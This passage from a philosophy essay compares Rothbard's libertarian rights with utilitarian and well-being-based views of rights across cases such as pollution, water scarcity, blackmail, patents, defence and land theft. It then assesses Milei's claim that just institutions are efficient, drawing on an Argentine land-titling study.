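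Each person's own good may even count against the constraint. Suppose six people know that one of them will be Daniel and the other five will be the gang's intended victims, but not which of them will be Daniel. Each has a five in six chance of dying if the rule forbids Clara to kill, and a one in six chance if it allows her to. Someone who cared only about their own survival would choose the rule that allows her to kill, without counting anyone else's well-being. An indirect utilitarian could answer that people would live in fear if others had this power over them, but that answer defends the constraint by its effects.

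Thomas Nagel and Frances Kamm defend the constraint by appealing to status. If Clara may kill Daniel, then everyone, including the five, is the sort of being that others may kill to save enough other people. If she may not, the gang still kills the five, but it wrongs people whom nobody was entitled to kill. This explains what the constraint expresses, though the five might reasonably prefer to survive, even with a lower status.

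The economist and philosopher Amartya Sen proposed a middle position, which he called a goal rights system. It counts respect for rights, alongside well-being, among the things that make an outcome good. In an example from 1982, a gang plans to beat up Ali, a shopkeeper. His friend Donna can warn him only by breaking into Charles's room to find a message that says where Ali has gone. A strict side constraint forbids the break-in. Utilitarianism might forbid it too, if the gang is large and would enjoy the beating enough. Sen can say that Ali's right not to be beaten matters more than Charles's privacy, so Donna should break in.

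If everyone ranks outcomes the same way, this reasoning also seems to imply that Clara should kill Daniel. Sen considered letting the ranking depend on who is judging. Clara could then judge a world in which she has murdered someone worse than one in which the gang has murdered five, while a bystander ranks them the other way round. This would allow the break-in and forbid the murder, but it doesn't explain why Clara's own part in a death should matter so much to her ranking.

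William Talbott is a philosopher who justifies rights by what they do for well-being, in a book that Murphy, in *Human Rights and Human Well-being*, reviews. He treats the dispute as one about the structure of moral theories. Act consequentialism ranks outcomes and tells everyone to bring about the best one, while rights give particular people claims that may not fit any ranking. Indirect theories like Mill's try to remove the conflict by using outcomes only to choose the rules. Besides Nozick's argument, Talbott discusses a paradox that Sen published in 1970, about two men and one copy of *Lady Chatterley's Lover*:

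| | First choice | Second choice | Last choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prude | Nobody reads it | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it |
| Lewd | Prude reads it | Lewd reads it | Nobody reads it |

Prude would rather read the book himself than let it corrupt Lewd, and Lewd would love to see Prude read it. Suppose each man has a right to decide whether he reads it. By Prude's right, nobody reading it is better than Prude reading it, and by Lewd's right, Lewd reading it is better than nobody reading it. But by the Pareto test, Prude reading it is better than Lewd reading it, because both men prefer it. The ranking is therefore circular, with each outcome worse than one of the others.

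The Pareto test doesn't compare one person's well-being with another's, yet it conflicts with even this small right when people care about how others live. Nozick answered that rights don't rank outcomes. Once Prude decides not to read the book and Lewd decides to read it, society has nothing left to choose. The two men could still agree that Prude will read it and Lewd won't, but enforcing the agreement would require someone to check that Prude was actually reading.

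## Institutions on which the two tests disagree

Rothbard and utilitarians condemn many of the same institutions, including slavery, but they disagree about pollution, scarce water, blackmail, patents, defence and stolen land. A utilitarian who judges each case directly may also disagree with someone who, like Mill and Yeager, derives rights from well-being and follows general rules.

### Pollution and small risks

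If a factory's smoke drifts onto a farm, Rothbard's test seems to require the factory to stop or get the farmer's consent, because the smoke invades land the farmer owns.

David Friedman (1989), in *The Machinery of Freedom*, thinks this argument would prohibit too much. Firing a thousand-megawatt laser at a neighbour's front door plainly violates her rights. But if her right is absolute, so does shining a torch at it. Carbon dioxide is a pollutant too, so people would need all their neighbours' permission to breathe out. *Does the non-aggression principle prohibit all pollution, including industry, driving, and flashlights?* applies the same reasoning to driving to work and lighting a fire at home.

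Small probabilities cause the same problem. If a man plays Russian roulette with someone else's head, the victim may knock the revolver away. But what if the revolver has a million chambers? Friedman asks whether a pilot whose plane can fly a thousand miles must get permission from everyone who lives within that distance before he takes off, since he might fall asleep and crash anywhere in it.

The obvious reply is that only significant invasions count. But if the owner decides what is significant, she can still forbid the torch. If somebody else decides based on the harm, consequences determine how far her right extends. Friedman adds that people who favour taxes could likewise say that a tax doesn't really injure those who benefit from what it pays for.

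*Response to J.C. Lester on David Friedman on Libertarian Theory* (Block, 2019) quotes Rothbard's answer that crossing a boundary is an invasion only if it interferes with the owner's use or enjoyment of the property. Nobody can sense radio waves, so Rothbard would allow them unless someone proved beyond reasonable doubt that they did harm. This is sensible for radio, but people can see a neighbour's lamp. Rothbard would have to judge the effects of each light, and say that a porch light doesn't interfere with anyone's enjoyment of a house but a floodlight might. Lester, in *A Critical Commentary on Block 2011*, also objects that most libertarians think a trespasser does wrong even if the owner never notices.

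Block had already tried to refute Friedman in *David Friedman and Libertarianism* (2011). As Lester quotes him, Block answered that the law ignores trifles, and that we can tell the colours of a rainbow apart even though they blend into one another. Lester correctly replies that Friedman was arguing that an *absolute* right forbids a torch and a laser equally, and never denied that the two differ.

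Block distinguishes a risk from a threat. He says flying is risky but doesn't at present threaten people on the ground. If the crash rate quadrupled and then quadrupled again, he thinks flying would approach a grey area that courts would have to settle. In *Libertarian Philosophy versus Propertarian Dogma*, Lester answers that a tiny threat is still a threat, and asks what principle the courts would use. Block doesn't supply one, and Nozick had admitted that he could hardly imagine one within the natural-rights tradition.

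Courts do face such claims. The Big Questions' *Bosonic Ka-Ching Theory* (2015) describes a Mr. Firstenberg, who demanded $1.43 million because he believed photons from a woman's ordinary household devices were damaging his health. His belief had essentially no scientific basis, but the case had gone on for five years.

Several people have proposed a line:

- **Lester** would compare what each side imposes on the other. Forbidding someone to use lamps imposes far more on him than his light imposes on the neighbours. Block objects that if he valued punching Lester at $100 and Lester minded it at only $80, Lester's method would permit the punch. Lester replies that a punch without consent still violates liberty. But since he compares impositions, he needs some reason to give Block's frustration so little weight.
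- **David Sobel**, whom the Mises Institute's *Property Rights and the Pollution Problem* discusses, suggests permitting an infringement if it does, say, twenty times as much good as harm. The philosopher Nicola Mulkeen objects that this would allow severe harm to a few people if enough others gained. One could limit the proposal to trivial infringements, but then someone must decide which are trivial, and Mr. Firstenberg didn't think his was.
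- **Mulkeen** excuses people who have no reasonable alternative, since nobody can live a normal life without polluting a little. The column likes this idea but notes that what counts as normal depends heavily on social convention.

A utilitarian would reduce pollution until further reductions cost more than they were worth. Suppose a factory's smoke does $60,000 of harm a year. One filter costs $10,000 a year and prevents $50,000 of the harm. A second costs $40,000 a year and prevents the other $10,000. The utilitarian would install only the first. But the remaining harm may all fall on one child with asthma, whose parents can fairly ask why she should suffer so that other people can buy cheaper goods. Making the factory compensate her is a good answer if she needs medicine, but it isn't a good answer if the smoke kills her.

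Someone who derives rights from well-being would set limits on smoke and risk in advance and give everyone a firm right against anything above those limits. Rabinowitz (1978), in *Emergent Problems and Optimal Solutions*, argues for something similar. He criticises Nozick for judging each risky act separately, when most people both create risks and bear them. Public rules can take account of both, and he thinks a democratic procedure might choose who makes the rules. The best objection is that some people bear much more risk than they create. For example, a child with asthma does not drive, and a limit that suits most people may still make her ill.

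Punishment raises the same problem, because courts can never be completely certain of guilt. Block puts the usual criminal standard of proof at about 95% and expects it might rise to 99.9% if judges who convicted innocent people faced criminal charges. Friedman also asks how much more than the stolen sum a thief should pay. Block says twice as much, plus the cost of catching him and something for the fright he caused. Lester at least derives his multiple from the chance of escape, so if one vandal in ten gets caught, he pays ten times the damage.

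### The last well and the overfull lifeboat

Suppose a man owns a spring and every other source of water nearby dries up. On Rothbard's theory, the first person to use the spring became its owner, and other people's thirst doesn't change that. The owner may therefore charge any price or refuse to sell. Block accepts this and calls it "the way the cookie crumbles". He compares the owner to someone who invents the only rocket to Mars just before the earth explodes.

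Nozick disagrees, though he too believes in natural property rights. Locke let people take things from nature if they left "enough and as good" for others, a condition known as the Lockean proviso. Nozick takes it to mean that making something one's own must not leave others worse off than if everyone had stayed free to use it. Most property meets this condition, because people produce more when they can own things. But nobody may take the only waterhole in a desert and charge whatever he likes, and the same limit applies to someone who owns the only water left after a disaster.

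Suppose the spring yields 1,000 litres a day, enough for 100 villagers to draw ten each, and the owner digs deeper and raises the yield to 1,500. On Nozick's view he must leave the villagers at least as well off as they would be with their ten litres, but he may charge for the extra 500. Block's comparison fails because the inventor of the rocket gives people a means of escape they would otherwise lack, whereas the owner of the spring controls water that was there before him. Nozick says a researcher who makes a new drug from easily available materials may refuse to sell it, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never made it.

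Rothbard's followers can object that fencing off any land leaves latecomers with less to choose from, so the proviso might threaten all property in land. Nozick answers by also counting the benefits of living in a society with private property. But he then has to compare how people live under two systems, much as a utilitarian does.

A utilitarian would make the owner share when people might otherwise die. Block makes the good reply that people look after water better when they can own it and profit from it. High prices in a drought may also bring in tankers from elsewhere. But if no tanker can arrive in time, a high price only determines which villagers drink. Someone who derives rights from well-being would have the law firmly protect ownership of wells but make an exception for emergencies, with payment for the owner's costs. The owner can still complain that villagers who never stored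 any water get the same share as those who did.

Rothbard discusses a lifeboat with eight places and more than eight people who need one. On his view, ownership of the boat decides who gets a place. If the owner or captain set rules before the wreck, or survives to set them, those rules stand, however bad they are. If the boat no longer has an owner, the first eight people to reach it own the places by homesteading them. People may race for the boat but not use force, and anyone who throws out one of the eight violates that person's rights and may be guilty of murder.

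Rothbard thinks the alternatives are worse, because "women and children first" implies that men have less right to live, and he sees no reason why drawing lots is especially fair. But a lottery gives every passenger the same chance, while Rothbard's rule favours fast runners and people whose cabins are near the boats. Locke's proviso does little to help the ninth passenger, because only eight people could have used the boat even if nobody had owned it.

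A utilitarian might give lifeboat seats to the people with most of their lives ahead of them, or to those who can row. Rothbard fairly asks who would decide. On a sinking ship, people could die while others argued about it. A rule announced in advance avoids that, and the best one is probably a law requiring ships to carry enough lifeboats. Rothbard would let shipowners and their customers settle how many to carry, and could add that safer ships mean more expensive tickets.

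Rothbard also says that lifeboat cases are too rare to test a theory, and that his own theory covers only what the law may forbid. Under that theory, an excluded passenger who forces his way aboard violates a right, but Rothbard doesn't say whether doing so is immoral.

### Blackmail

Smith learns that Jones is having an affair and offers to keep quiet for $20,000. Rothbard would allow this, without calling it decent:

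1. Smith owns himself, so he may tell people what he knows.
2. He may also say nothing.
3. He may take payment for doing either.
4. So he may sell Jones his silence, and if he takes the money and talks anyway, he is a thief.

Rothbard quotes Block's argument that a blackmailer treats his target better than a gossip does, because the gossip reveals the secret without giving the target a chance to prevent it. A ban on blackmail might therefore lead to more secrets being exposed.

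Nozick objects that the exchange is unproductive. A customer who buys bread is better off than if the baker had nothing to do with him, but Jones would be better off if Smith had never heard of him. This alone doesn't condemn the deal, because a neighbour who really wants to build an ugly extension may charge for giving up the plan. Smith's deal is worse because he has no use for the secret except to be paid for keeping it. Nozick would let him charge only what silence costs him. If a newspaper would pay $3,000 for the story, he may ask Jones for $3,000 but not $20,000. This limit also addresses much of Block's worry, because Smith then has no financial reason to prefer the newspaper.

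Rothbard counts every voluntary contract as productive because he compares paying Smith with being exposed, not with Smith's absence. The weakness in Nozick's position is that Smith is free to publish. Nozick still has to explain why the law may stop Smith from charging more to stay silent, which he is also free to do.

For a utilitarian, the $20,000 matters less than what people do to get it. Smith might spend $15,000 having people followed, which helps nobody, and his victims would live in fear of the next demand. But fear of blackmail may discourage bad behaviour, and some secrets ought to come out. If Jones were hiding a dangerous fault in the cars he sells, his customers would need Smith to reveal it. The utilitarian verdict therefore depends on the secret, though it will usually go against the blackmailer.

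A general ban on demanding money for silence is easier to apply than a case-by-case rule, because a court can hardly weigh each secret without revealing it. Rothbard's best argument against a ban is that its boundaries are unclear. Suppose Jones learns that Smith knows his secret and offers to pay before Smith asks. It is unclear whether Smith may refuse and ask for more, or whether he may mention that he is about to publish without asking for money. A law can permit unprompted offers and forbid demands, but courts will find some hints hard to classify.

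### Patents

Rothbard lets inventors restrict copying only through the terms on which they sell. In his example, Brown sells mousetraps stamped "copyright", and so sells every right in them except the right to make and sell copies. If a customer, Green, sells copies, he steals the right that Brown kept. If Black sees Green's trap and copies it, Rothbard holds him liable too, because Green had no right to copy that he could pass on. But Black may sell the same trap if he invented it independently, and Brown has to prove that he didn't. A patent would stop even an independent inventor, so it fails Rothbard's test.

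Black, the copier, is the difficult case for Rothbard because he used his own wood and wire and never agreed to Brown's terms. Rothbard says that Black's title to the idea in his head can be no greater than Green's. Yet when Rothbard rejects a right to privacy, he says nobody can own the knowledge in someone else's head. If that is true, Brown's terms bind only Green, and once Black has seen the trap, anyone may copy it.

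Nozick proposed that a patent should last only until someone else would have made the invention. This follows from his proviso, because a longer patent would leave that later inventor worse off. He preferred a time limit to exempting everyone who invents the thing independently, because once an invention is well known, it is hard to tell who would have invented it on their own.

That limit has little to do with what research costs. Suppose a drug costs $100 million to develop and earns $10 million a year under a patent and nothing after it expires. If someone else would have found the drug in four years, the patent lasts four years and brings in only $40 million, so a firm that foresees this won't develop it. If it would have taken forty years, the firm gets $400 million, and patients pay high prices for thirty years after the firm has recovered its costs. If we ignore interest and the cost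 of failed drugs, a utilitarian would want this patent to last somewhat more than ten years.

Legislators can't make this calculation for every invention, so someone who derives rights from well-being would choose one term for all of them, or one for each industry. The second inventor has the best complaint against this. He may have worked for years without copying anyone, yet the law forbids him to use his own discovery. A rule that let him go on using it might do little harm. The whole utilitarian case for patents depends on whether they lead to more useful inventions. If they don't, utilitarians should oppose them, as Rothbard does.

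### Defence paid for by taxes

An army that keeps invaders out protects everybody in the country, including people who refuse to pay for it. Suppose a million people each value this protection at $2,000 a year, and an adequate army costs $500 million, or $500 each. If everyone pays, each person gains $1,500. But one person's $500 buys only a millionth of the army. If safety rises in proportion to spending, his payment is worth this much to him:

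$2,000 × 1/1,000,000 = $0.002

He therefore does better to keep the $500, whatever the others do, and the same is true of everyone else. Economists call this the free-rider problem. Some people still give out of loyalty or generosity, but they may give far too little. Each person could promise to pay only if enough others did. That might work for fifty households that need a sea wall, but among a million people many would still hope that the rest would manage without them.

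Rothbard's test condemns every tax, so people must buy defence voluntarily or do without. His best argument is that an unrequested benefit creates no debt. For example, a woman who plants a beautiful front garden can't bill people who walk past.

Friedman would like to live without a government, but he describes a war that makes this view very hard to hold. A vicious totalitarian state is about to invade. So many soldiers will die that few people volunteer at any wage, though everyone would rather all fight than let the enemy win. Taxes high enough to starve anyone who didn't enlist would be no less coercive than a draft. Friedman says that principle might forbid him to enforce a draft himself, but he would still hope that someone less principled imposed one.

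Friedman finds a similar conflict in a smaller case. A madman is about to shoot into a crowd, and the only way to stop him is to use a rifle whose owner has forbidden anyone to touch it. Friedman would hope that somebody took the rifle, though by his principles he would have to disapprove of whoever did. He considers this uncomfortable but not contradictory.

Block replies that a hero should take the rifle and owe its owner a debt, and that in the war a hero should impose the draft and then stand trial for mass kidnapping, though perhaps nobody would want to punish him. Block thinks the society would deserve its enslavement if no such hero came forward. Lester compares this to blaming a burglary victim for not having an alarm. He also suggests that people might flee the country or offer a billion-dollar bounty for killing the enemy's leaders, though he admits that one could change the example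 to rule this out. Econlib (2010) reports a similar move by Block, who imagines Martians who will blow up the earth if people adopt certain libertarian policies. He refuses to let the earth perish and turns libertarianism into a theory of punishment. Such a theory gives the hero no guidance beforehand, as with the shove out of the path of a truck, though Block evidently wants him to violate the right.

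A utilitarian would tax people for defence if the protection outweighed the full expense, including that of collecting the tax, and the harm a government might do with the army. That harm can be very large. Friedman expects that a government with the power to conscript would be much more likely to use it when it shouldn't than in the rare case where it should. Some people, such as a pacifist who would pay to have no army, also get no benefit but must still give $500.

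Someone who derives rights from well-being would protect earnings against arbitrary seizure but allow a general tax, set in advance, for things people need but won't adequately fund themselves. Rothbard would say that governments can stretch this exception to cover almost anything. They often try to, so the law needs to put the burden of proof on whoever proposes the tax.

### Land seized generations ago

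In Rothbard's example, Henry Jones I seizes a farm from James Smith, and generations later Henry Jones X holds it. Since Jones I never owned the farm, he couldn't pass it on. The farm belongs to Smith's heirs if they can be identified. Otherwise the present holder keeps it, provided he isn't the thief. As with the stolen car, an innocent buyer must give the land back, though he may move or demolish any buildings he put up and can sue the seller. Rothbard admits this may seem harsh, but expects buyers to protect themselves by searching old records and insuring their titles. He rejects the common-law rule that an intruder becomes the owner after twenty years because he considers the period arbitrary.

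Rothbard is more radical about landlords. If a family took land by force and still collects rent from the people who farm it, he considers those farmers the true owners, even if they are unrelated to the original victims, and he would give the landlord no compensation. He thought this would transfer a great deal of land in Asia, the Middle East and Latin America. A utilitarian may well agree with him if the farmers gain more than the landlords lose.

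The two tests are more likely to disagree about an ordinary house or farm. Suppose Smith had three children, and each descendant also had three. The sixth generation contains 3⁶ = 729 heirs. Robinson, who knew nothing of the theft, paid $300,000 for the farm and lives there. Returning it would leave him without a home, give each heir about $412, and make other homeowners worry about their titles. A utilitarian would probably let Robinson stay and perhaps compensate the heirs from public funds.

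Rothbard's objection that this ratifies a theft is strongest if Smith's descendants are still poor because of the theft, but then a utilitarian should also give their claim more weight. Rothbard's own rule relies on a guess that Smith's heirs would otherwise own the farm today, when Smith might have sold it or gambled it away. The rule also favours families whose records have survived, which are often rich.

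Someone who derives rights from well-being would set a time limit on claims to recover stolen property. The thief would never gain title, but an honest buyer would after a fixed number of years, and the victims could still claim money from whoever profited. Any particular number is arbitrary, as Rothbard says, but people need to know when their homes are safe from such claims. The better objection is that many victims had no court that would hear them, so a fair limit would start to run only once they had one.

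### Values, facts and the definition of property

| Case | Rothbard | Utilitarian | Rights justified by well-being | Main source of disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution and risk | Forbid what interferes with an owner's use | Reduce it while the benefit exceeds the cost | Limits fixed in advance | Definition of property |
| Last well | Owner may refuse | Make him share | Firm title with an emergency exception | Values |
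| Lifeboat | Owner's rules, or first come | Save those who benefit most | Rule announced in advance | Values |
| Blackmail | Allow | Usually forbid | Forbid demands | Values and facts |
| Patents | Allow only terms of sale | Long enough to pay for research | One fixed term | Definition and facts |
| Tax-funded defence | Forbid | Allow if worth the cost | Allow under a general law | Values and facts |
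| Old land theft | Return to identifiable heirs | Usually leave, perhaps compensate | Time limit for honest buyers | Values |

The two positions based on well-being disagree mainly about facts, such as how often officials make mistakes when they judge cases one by one. Their disagreement with Rothbard is partly about values, because he would still side with the owner of the well even if everyone agreed on how many villagers would die of thirst.

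Pollution and patents are different, because people who all accept the nonaggression principle can still disagree about whether property includes a right to keep out light or to stop others from copying an idea. Owning one's body doesn't settle either question. Rothbard settled the first by asking whether light or radio waves interfere with the owner's use and enjoyment of the property, so even his test depends partly on consequences. Evidence that patents discouraged invention would lead utilitarians to oppose them, as Rothbard did, but he would still have opposed them if the evidence showed that they encouraged it.

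## Whether protecting rights makes people better off

Rothbard wrote that he would support free markets even if a despotism turned out to be more productive. Nobody would face that choice if just institutions always made people more prosperous than unjust ones. Milei (2026), the president of Argentina, claimed that they do in his *Address to the World Economic Forum*, given in Davos on 21 January. He began by declaring Machiavelli dead, meaning that politicians don't have to choose between what works and what is right. He said that what is fair "cannot be inefficient" and that what is efficient cannot be unfair.

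Milei, an economist, told his audience that he agreed with Rothbard even as president. He first argued that capitalism is just because it respects people's rights and so gives each person his due. On his account, people have natural rights to life and liberty, and they come to own things by working for them, receiving them as gifts or being the first to appropriate them.

Milei quoted Hans-Hermann Hoppe, a follower of Rothbard, to show that capitalism is also efficient. Hoppe argues that any departure from these rules takes property from people who use things, produce and trade, and gives it to people who don't. He says people then produce less and take less care of what they have, so their standard of living falls.

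Hoppe overlooks what a government does with the property it takes. Suppose 100 farmers each pay a $50 tax for a bridge that saves each of them $80 in transport costs. The tax takes money from producers but leaves each of them $30 better off. Hoppe could answer that the farmers would have built the bridge anyway, but that prediction might be wrong.

Milei also called it unacceptable "to sacrifice justice on the altar of efficiency", and said that if utilitarian politics clashed with moral values, people would have to discard its foundations as unjust. Evidence about prosperity therefore can't change his verdict on capitalism, but it matters a great deal to utilitarians, because if he is right about efficiency, they should want the same institutions as Rothbard.

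### Dynamic efficiency

For his claim about economic growth, Milei relied on the Spanish economist Jesús Huerta de Soto. Economists usually call an economy efficient if no change would pass the Pareto test. Huerta de Soto (2009), in *Four Hundred Years of Dynamic Efficiency*, calls this *static* efficiency, because it concerns only whether people waste any of the resources they already have, given existing technology. *Dynamic* efficiency is the capacity of a person, firm or whole economy to encourage entrepreneurial creativity and coordination. He finds both ideas in the Greek writer Xenophon, who thought a family could enlarge its estate by keeping the household in good order or by trading.

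Coordination here means bringing together people whose plans don't yet match. If apples are rotting in a village while a nearby town is short of them, a trader who notices can buy them cheaply and sell them in the town at a profit. The villagers stop wasting apples, and the town gets some.

The distinction matters for justice because of a theorem in welfare economics. Under certain idealised conditions, a competitive market can reach any efficient outcome, provided the government first redistributes what people start with. This suggests that a society can choose whatever distribution it considers fair and leave the rest to the market. Huerta de Soto, in *The relationship between ethics and dynamic efficiency*, objects that there is no fixed stock of resources to distribute. People continually create new ones, and they would lose their reason to do so if others could take the results. He concludes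 that the only system of justice compatible with dynamic efficiency is private property in whatever people create or discover, and that this system is also sufficient for it.

Huerta de Soto is right that production depends on distribution, since taxes affect how much people work and invest. But to show that full private property is necessary, he has to show that people must be able to keep everything. Suppose an inventor will do a year's work only if she can keep at least $60,000, and she expects to earn $100,000 from it. A 30% tax leaves her $70,000, so she goes ahead. A 50% tax leaves her $50,000, so she doesn't. The lower tax will still stop some less profitable inventions, but it may also fund schools that train future inventors, so its overall effect on creativity is unclear.

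His own examples suggest that private property isn't sufficient either. In the same text, he warns that if husbands commonly left their wives for younger women, fewer people would marry and have children, and dynamic efficiency would suffer. He thinks the spread of immoral behaviour can eventually paralyse the whole process. Leaving a wife doesn't violate anyone's property rights, so on this account a society could respect everyone's property and still stagnate. He still doesn't want the state to enforce personal morality, because he thinks that would also cause severe inefficiency.

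Huerta de Soto also thinks his principle makes Locke's proviso unnecessary, because nobody loses anything when a person keeps what didn't exist before. That may be true of a new drug, but not of a spring that was there before its owner. Read literally, the principle also seems to favour patents, because an inventor whose rivals copy her work doesn't get all its results, yet Rothbard's test rules patents out.

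### A definition, a prediction or a finding

The claim that just institutions are always efficient could be true by definition. Huerta de Soto defines the fairest society as the one that most promotes its members' creativity, and dynamic efficiency as the extent to which an economy promotes creativity and coordination. Under those definitions, a fair society is almost bound to be efficient. But then the claim doesn't show that people live well under just institutions. A society might lead the world in new products while thousands of its children die of a disease that a cheap vaccine would prevent.

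The definition also won't persuade anyone who has a different idea of justice. Latinoamérica21's *Milei resurrects Machiavelli* (2026) objects that Milei keeps liberty from the French Revolution's "liberty, equality, and fraternity" and ignores the other two. Someone who cares about equality can accept everything he says about entrepreneurs and still think the results are unfair.

The claim could instead be a prediction of economic theory. Federico Sturzenegger, Milei's minister for deregulation, wrote in a post quoted in El Cronista's *Lo que dejó Davos* that with more state there is less justice and less efficiency. His example was rent control, which affects the value of the owner's property. Most economists would agree about this example, because landlords who earn less build and repair less. But standard theory also predicts that people acting separately will spend too little on defence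 and disease control, so it doesn't predict that *every* extension of the state makes people worse off. Milei avoids this conclusion by denying that market failures exist.

The claim could instead be a finding. Mises Wire's *Machiavelli Is Dead*, which defends the speech, calls it "empirical" that eroding property rights leads to stagnation and poverty. Its examples are Argentina, where governments used price controls and printed money to cover their deficits, and Venezuela, where controls on food prices led to empty shelves. These policies did serious harm, but they were so severe that we can't infer from them whether Denmark would be better off without taxes.

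Milei told the forum that under his government inflation had fallen from 300% to 30% and poverty from 57% to 27%. It is similarly hard to tell how much of this came from greater respect for property, because we don't know what would have happened under a government that balanced the budget but deregulated nothing. Argentina also still collects taxes, so it doesn't meet Rothbard's test.

### Jeffrey Friedman's criticism

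People who move between these readings can make their case look stronger than it is. Jeffrey Friedman (1997), in *What's wrong with libertarianism*, argued that libertarians do something like this with their two main arguments. He thought their evidence for the benefits of capitalism was too weak to convince anyone who didn't already share their philosophy, and that the philosophy was too contradictory to convince anyone who didn't already expect good consequences. In his view, libertarians use both arguments because each hides the weaknesses of the other.

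Suppose a city pays for a clinic with taxes. A critic of libertarianism says that the clinic saves lives, and a libertarian answers that taxation is theft. When the critic asks why taking a few dollars is worse than letting someone die, the libertarian answers that government clinics don't really save lives in the long run. Both answers could be right, but the libertarian has given neither a theory of rights that justifies letting people die to avoid the tax nor evidence that government clinics fail to save lives.

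It is reasonable to support one conclusion with two arguments. Barnett compared using both moral rights and consequences to adding a column of figures from the top and then from the bottom. But the second sum is a useful check only if the person adding doesn't copy the first answer. More seriously, the two arguments usually support different conclusions. The evidence concerns fairly secure property in countries that levy taxes, while Rothbard's moral argument is for absolute property rights. Presenting them together may make the evidence seem to support absolute rights.

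Lester (2003), in *What's Wrong with "What's Wrong with Libertarianism"*, replied that Friedman misunderstood both liberty and justification. As a critical rationalist, Lester thinks that nobody can prove a theory and that people should hold the one that best survives criticism. Libertarians may therefore not have to prove their philosophy, but they still have to test any claim about what makes people prosperous.

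Equitable Growth's *Jeffrey Friedman* makes a different criticism of him. It calls the evidence for the benefits of capitalism very strong, but only when governments also correct market failures, among which it counts the distribution of income. If so, this evidence weakens the case for Rothbard's version of markets.

### Why comparing countries is not enough

Milei said in an earlier speech (*Javier Milei Speech in Davos*, 2024) that free countries are 12 times richer than repressed ones and that their citizens live 25% longer. These are large differences, but the comparison doesn't show that freedom caused them.

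One reason is *confounding*, which occurs when some third factor affects both of the things being compared. Peace, for example, makes property safer and also helps people live longer. Suppose a city has 100 families with titles to their land and 100 without. Of the titled families, 80 have steady jobs, but of the untitled ones only 20 do. Suppose also that 90% of families with steady jobs live in brick houses, against 30% of other families, whether or not they have titles. The brick houses then number:

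Titled: 80 × 0.9 + 20 × 0.3 = 78

Untitled: 20 × 0.9 + 80 × 0.3 = 42

Titles seem to nearly double the number of brick houses, although in this example they have no effect at all.

The other reason is *reverse causation*. Secure property rights may make a country rich, but a rich country can also afford honest judges and an accurate land registry. Both could be true, and we can't tell from a simple comparison how much each contributes.

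Many researchers have compared how people live with their country's score on an index of economic freedom. In 2014 the economists Joshua Hall and Robert Lawson counted 198 empirical studies that used the Fraser Institute's index. More than two thirds linked economic freedom to good outcomes, such as faster growth or greater happiness, and fewer than 4% linked it to bad ones. This is impressive, but Lawson helps produce the index, and a count gives weak studies as much weight as strong ones.

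The index also combines several things, including secure property, sound money and small government, so we can't tell from a high score which of these helps people. Denmark and Finland have very secure property, yet their governments take more than 40% of national income in taxes. Both countries regularly come at or near the top in surveys of life satisfaction. The same confounding applies here, so this doesn't prove that taxes make people satisfied, but it does show that people can live very well under governments that Rothbard considered systematic robbers.

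### Land titles in Greater Buenos Aires

Researchers would ideally assign rights by lottery, to separate the effect of a right from the characteristics of the people who have it. *Property rights for the poor* (Galiani and Schargrodsky, 2010) studies an accident in Argentina that came close to this. In 1981, about 1,800 families occupied wasteland in Quilmes, on the outskirts of Buenos Aires. A Catholic chapel organised the families, who divided the land into neat parcels to keep it from becoming a shantytown. They thought the land belonged to the state, but it was made up of thirteen privately owned tracts.

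In 1984 the provincial legislature passed a law to force the owners to sell and give the squatters titles. Eight owners accepted the compensation, and five sued for more. Squatters on most of the land the eight gave up in the main area got titles in 1989. One lawsuit ended, and the families on that tract got titles in 1998, but the other four were unresolved when Galiani and Schargrodsky wrote. Neighbours on nearly identical parcels therefore had different rights because of decisions about lawsuits made by owners who were strangers to them.

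The squatters couldn't have chosen the luckier parcels, because in 1981 nobody knew there would be a law. The government offered the owners who sued about the same price per square metre as it offered the others. The owners who sued were more often groups of relatives, who perhaps found it harder to agree. The two groups of squatter families were similar in age, schooling and nationality when they arrived.

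In 2003 interviewers surveyed 467 households in the main area, and architects inspected the houses from outside. The researchers compared only the 313 households that had arrived before 1986, when the owners made their decisions, because later arrivals might have picked a parcel for its legal status. To establish when people had arrived, interviewers asked where they had been living when Diego Maradona scored his "Hand of God" goal against England that year. A second survey in 2007 followed 633 of their children.

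| Outcome | Without a title | With a title |
|---|---|---|
| Houses with good walls | 50% | 70% |
| Houses with a good roof | 32% | 47% |
| Floor area | 68 m² | 76 m² |
| People in the household | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Children who finished secondary school | 26% | 53% |

Families with titles invested more in their houses, had fewer children and took in fewer relatives. Their children stayed in school longer, by about 0.7 years on average. But the titles did little to help families borrow and didn't raise the earnings of household heads. This counts against the economist Hernando de Soto's argument that titles would quickly reduce poverty by letting poor people borrow against their land. Galiani and Schargrodsky expect titles to help more slowly, through better houses and schooling.

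Cameron, Whitney and Winters (2015), in *The effects of land titling on the urban poor*, reanalysed the data and got the same results, including with other statistical methods. But they couldn't obtain the questionnaires, so they couldn't check how the original researchers had turned answers into variables.

The study has other weaknesses. Thirteen owners' decisions determined who could get a title, so chance differences between tracts matter more than they would if titles had been assigned separately to hundreds of households. Galiani and Schargrodsky allowed for this in their statistics, but the number of owners is still small. Some families had also moved away before 2003, and slightly more had left the untitled parcels. The figure for finishing secondary school covers only young people aged 18 to 20. A title also gave a family wealth, since comparable land was worth up to seven months'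 income for a poor household, so part of the effect may come from being richer rather than more secure.

However, the untitled families paid no rent, and the law had already ordered the owners to give up the land. The study compares formal title with occupation that the authorities tolerated, so people who live in daily fear of eviction might gain more from a title.

Whether better housing makes people better off depends on what well-being is, though schooling and housing would probably count on any of the usual accounts. Galiani and Schargrodsky (2016), in *The Deregularization of Land Titles*, summarise two related studies of the same neighbourhood. One found that titles reduced teenage pregnancy and improved children's weight for their height, but not their height for their age. The other found that people with titles held more individualistic and materialistic beliefs. Someone who measures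 well-being by satisfied preferences may find it harder to judge a policy that also changes what people value.

### Whose rights the titles protected

The families in Quilmes gained from secure property, but they got it through a policy that fails Rothbard's test whether or not the thirteen tracts had legitimate owners. If they did, the squatters were trespassers, and the government forced the owners to sell. If nobody had ever used the land, the squatters had a good claim to be its first owners, and the government used taxpayers' money to pay people who didn't own it.

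So the study supports giving people secure rights to their homes, but not treating existing titles as inviolable, because the benefits depended on overriding some. The researchers didn't measure what the former owners and taxpayers lost. They mention in a footnote that titles might encourage new squatters to invade other people's land, and anyone applying the utility test would have to count that risk.

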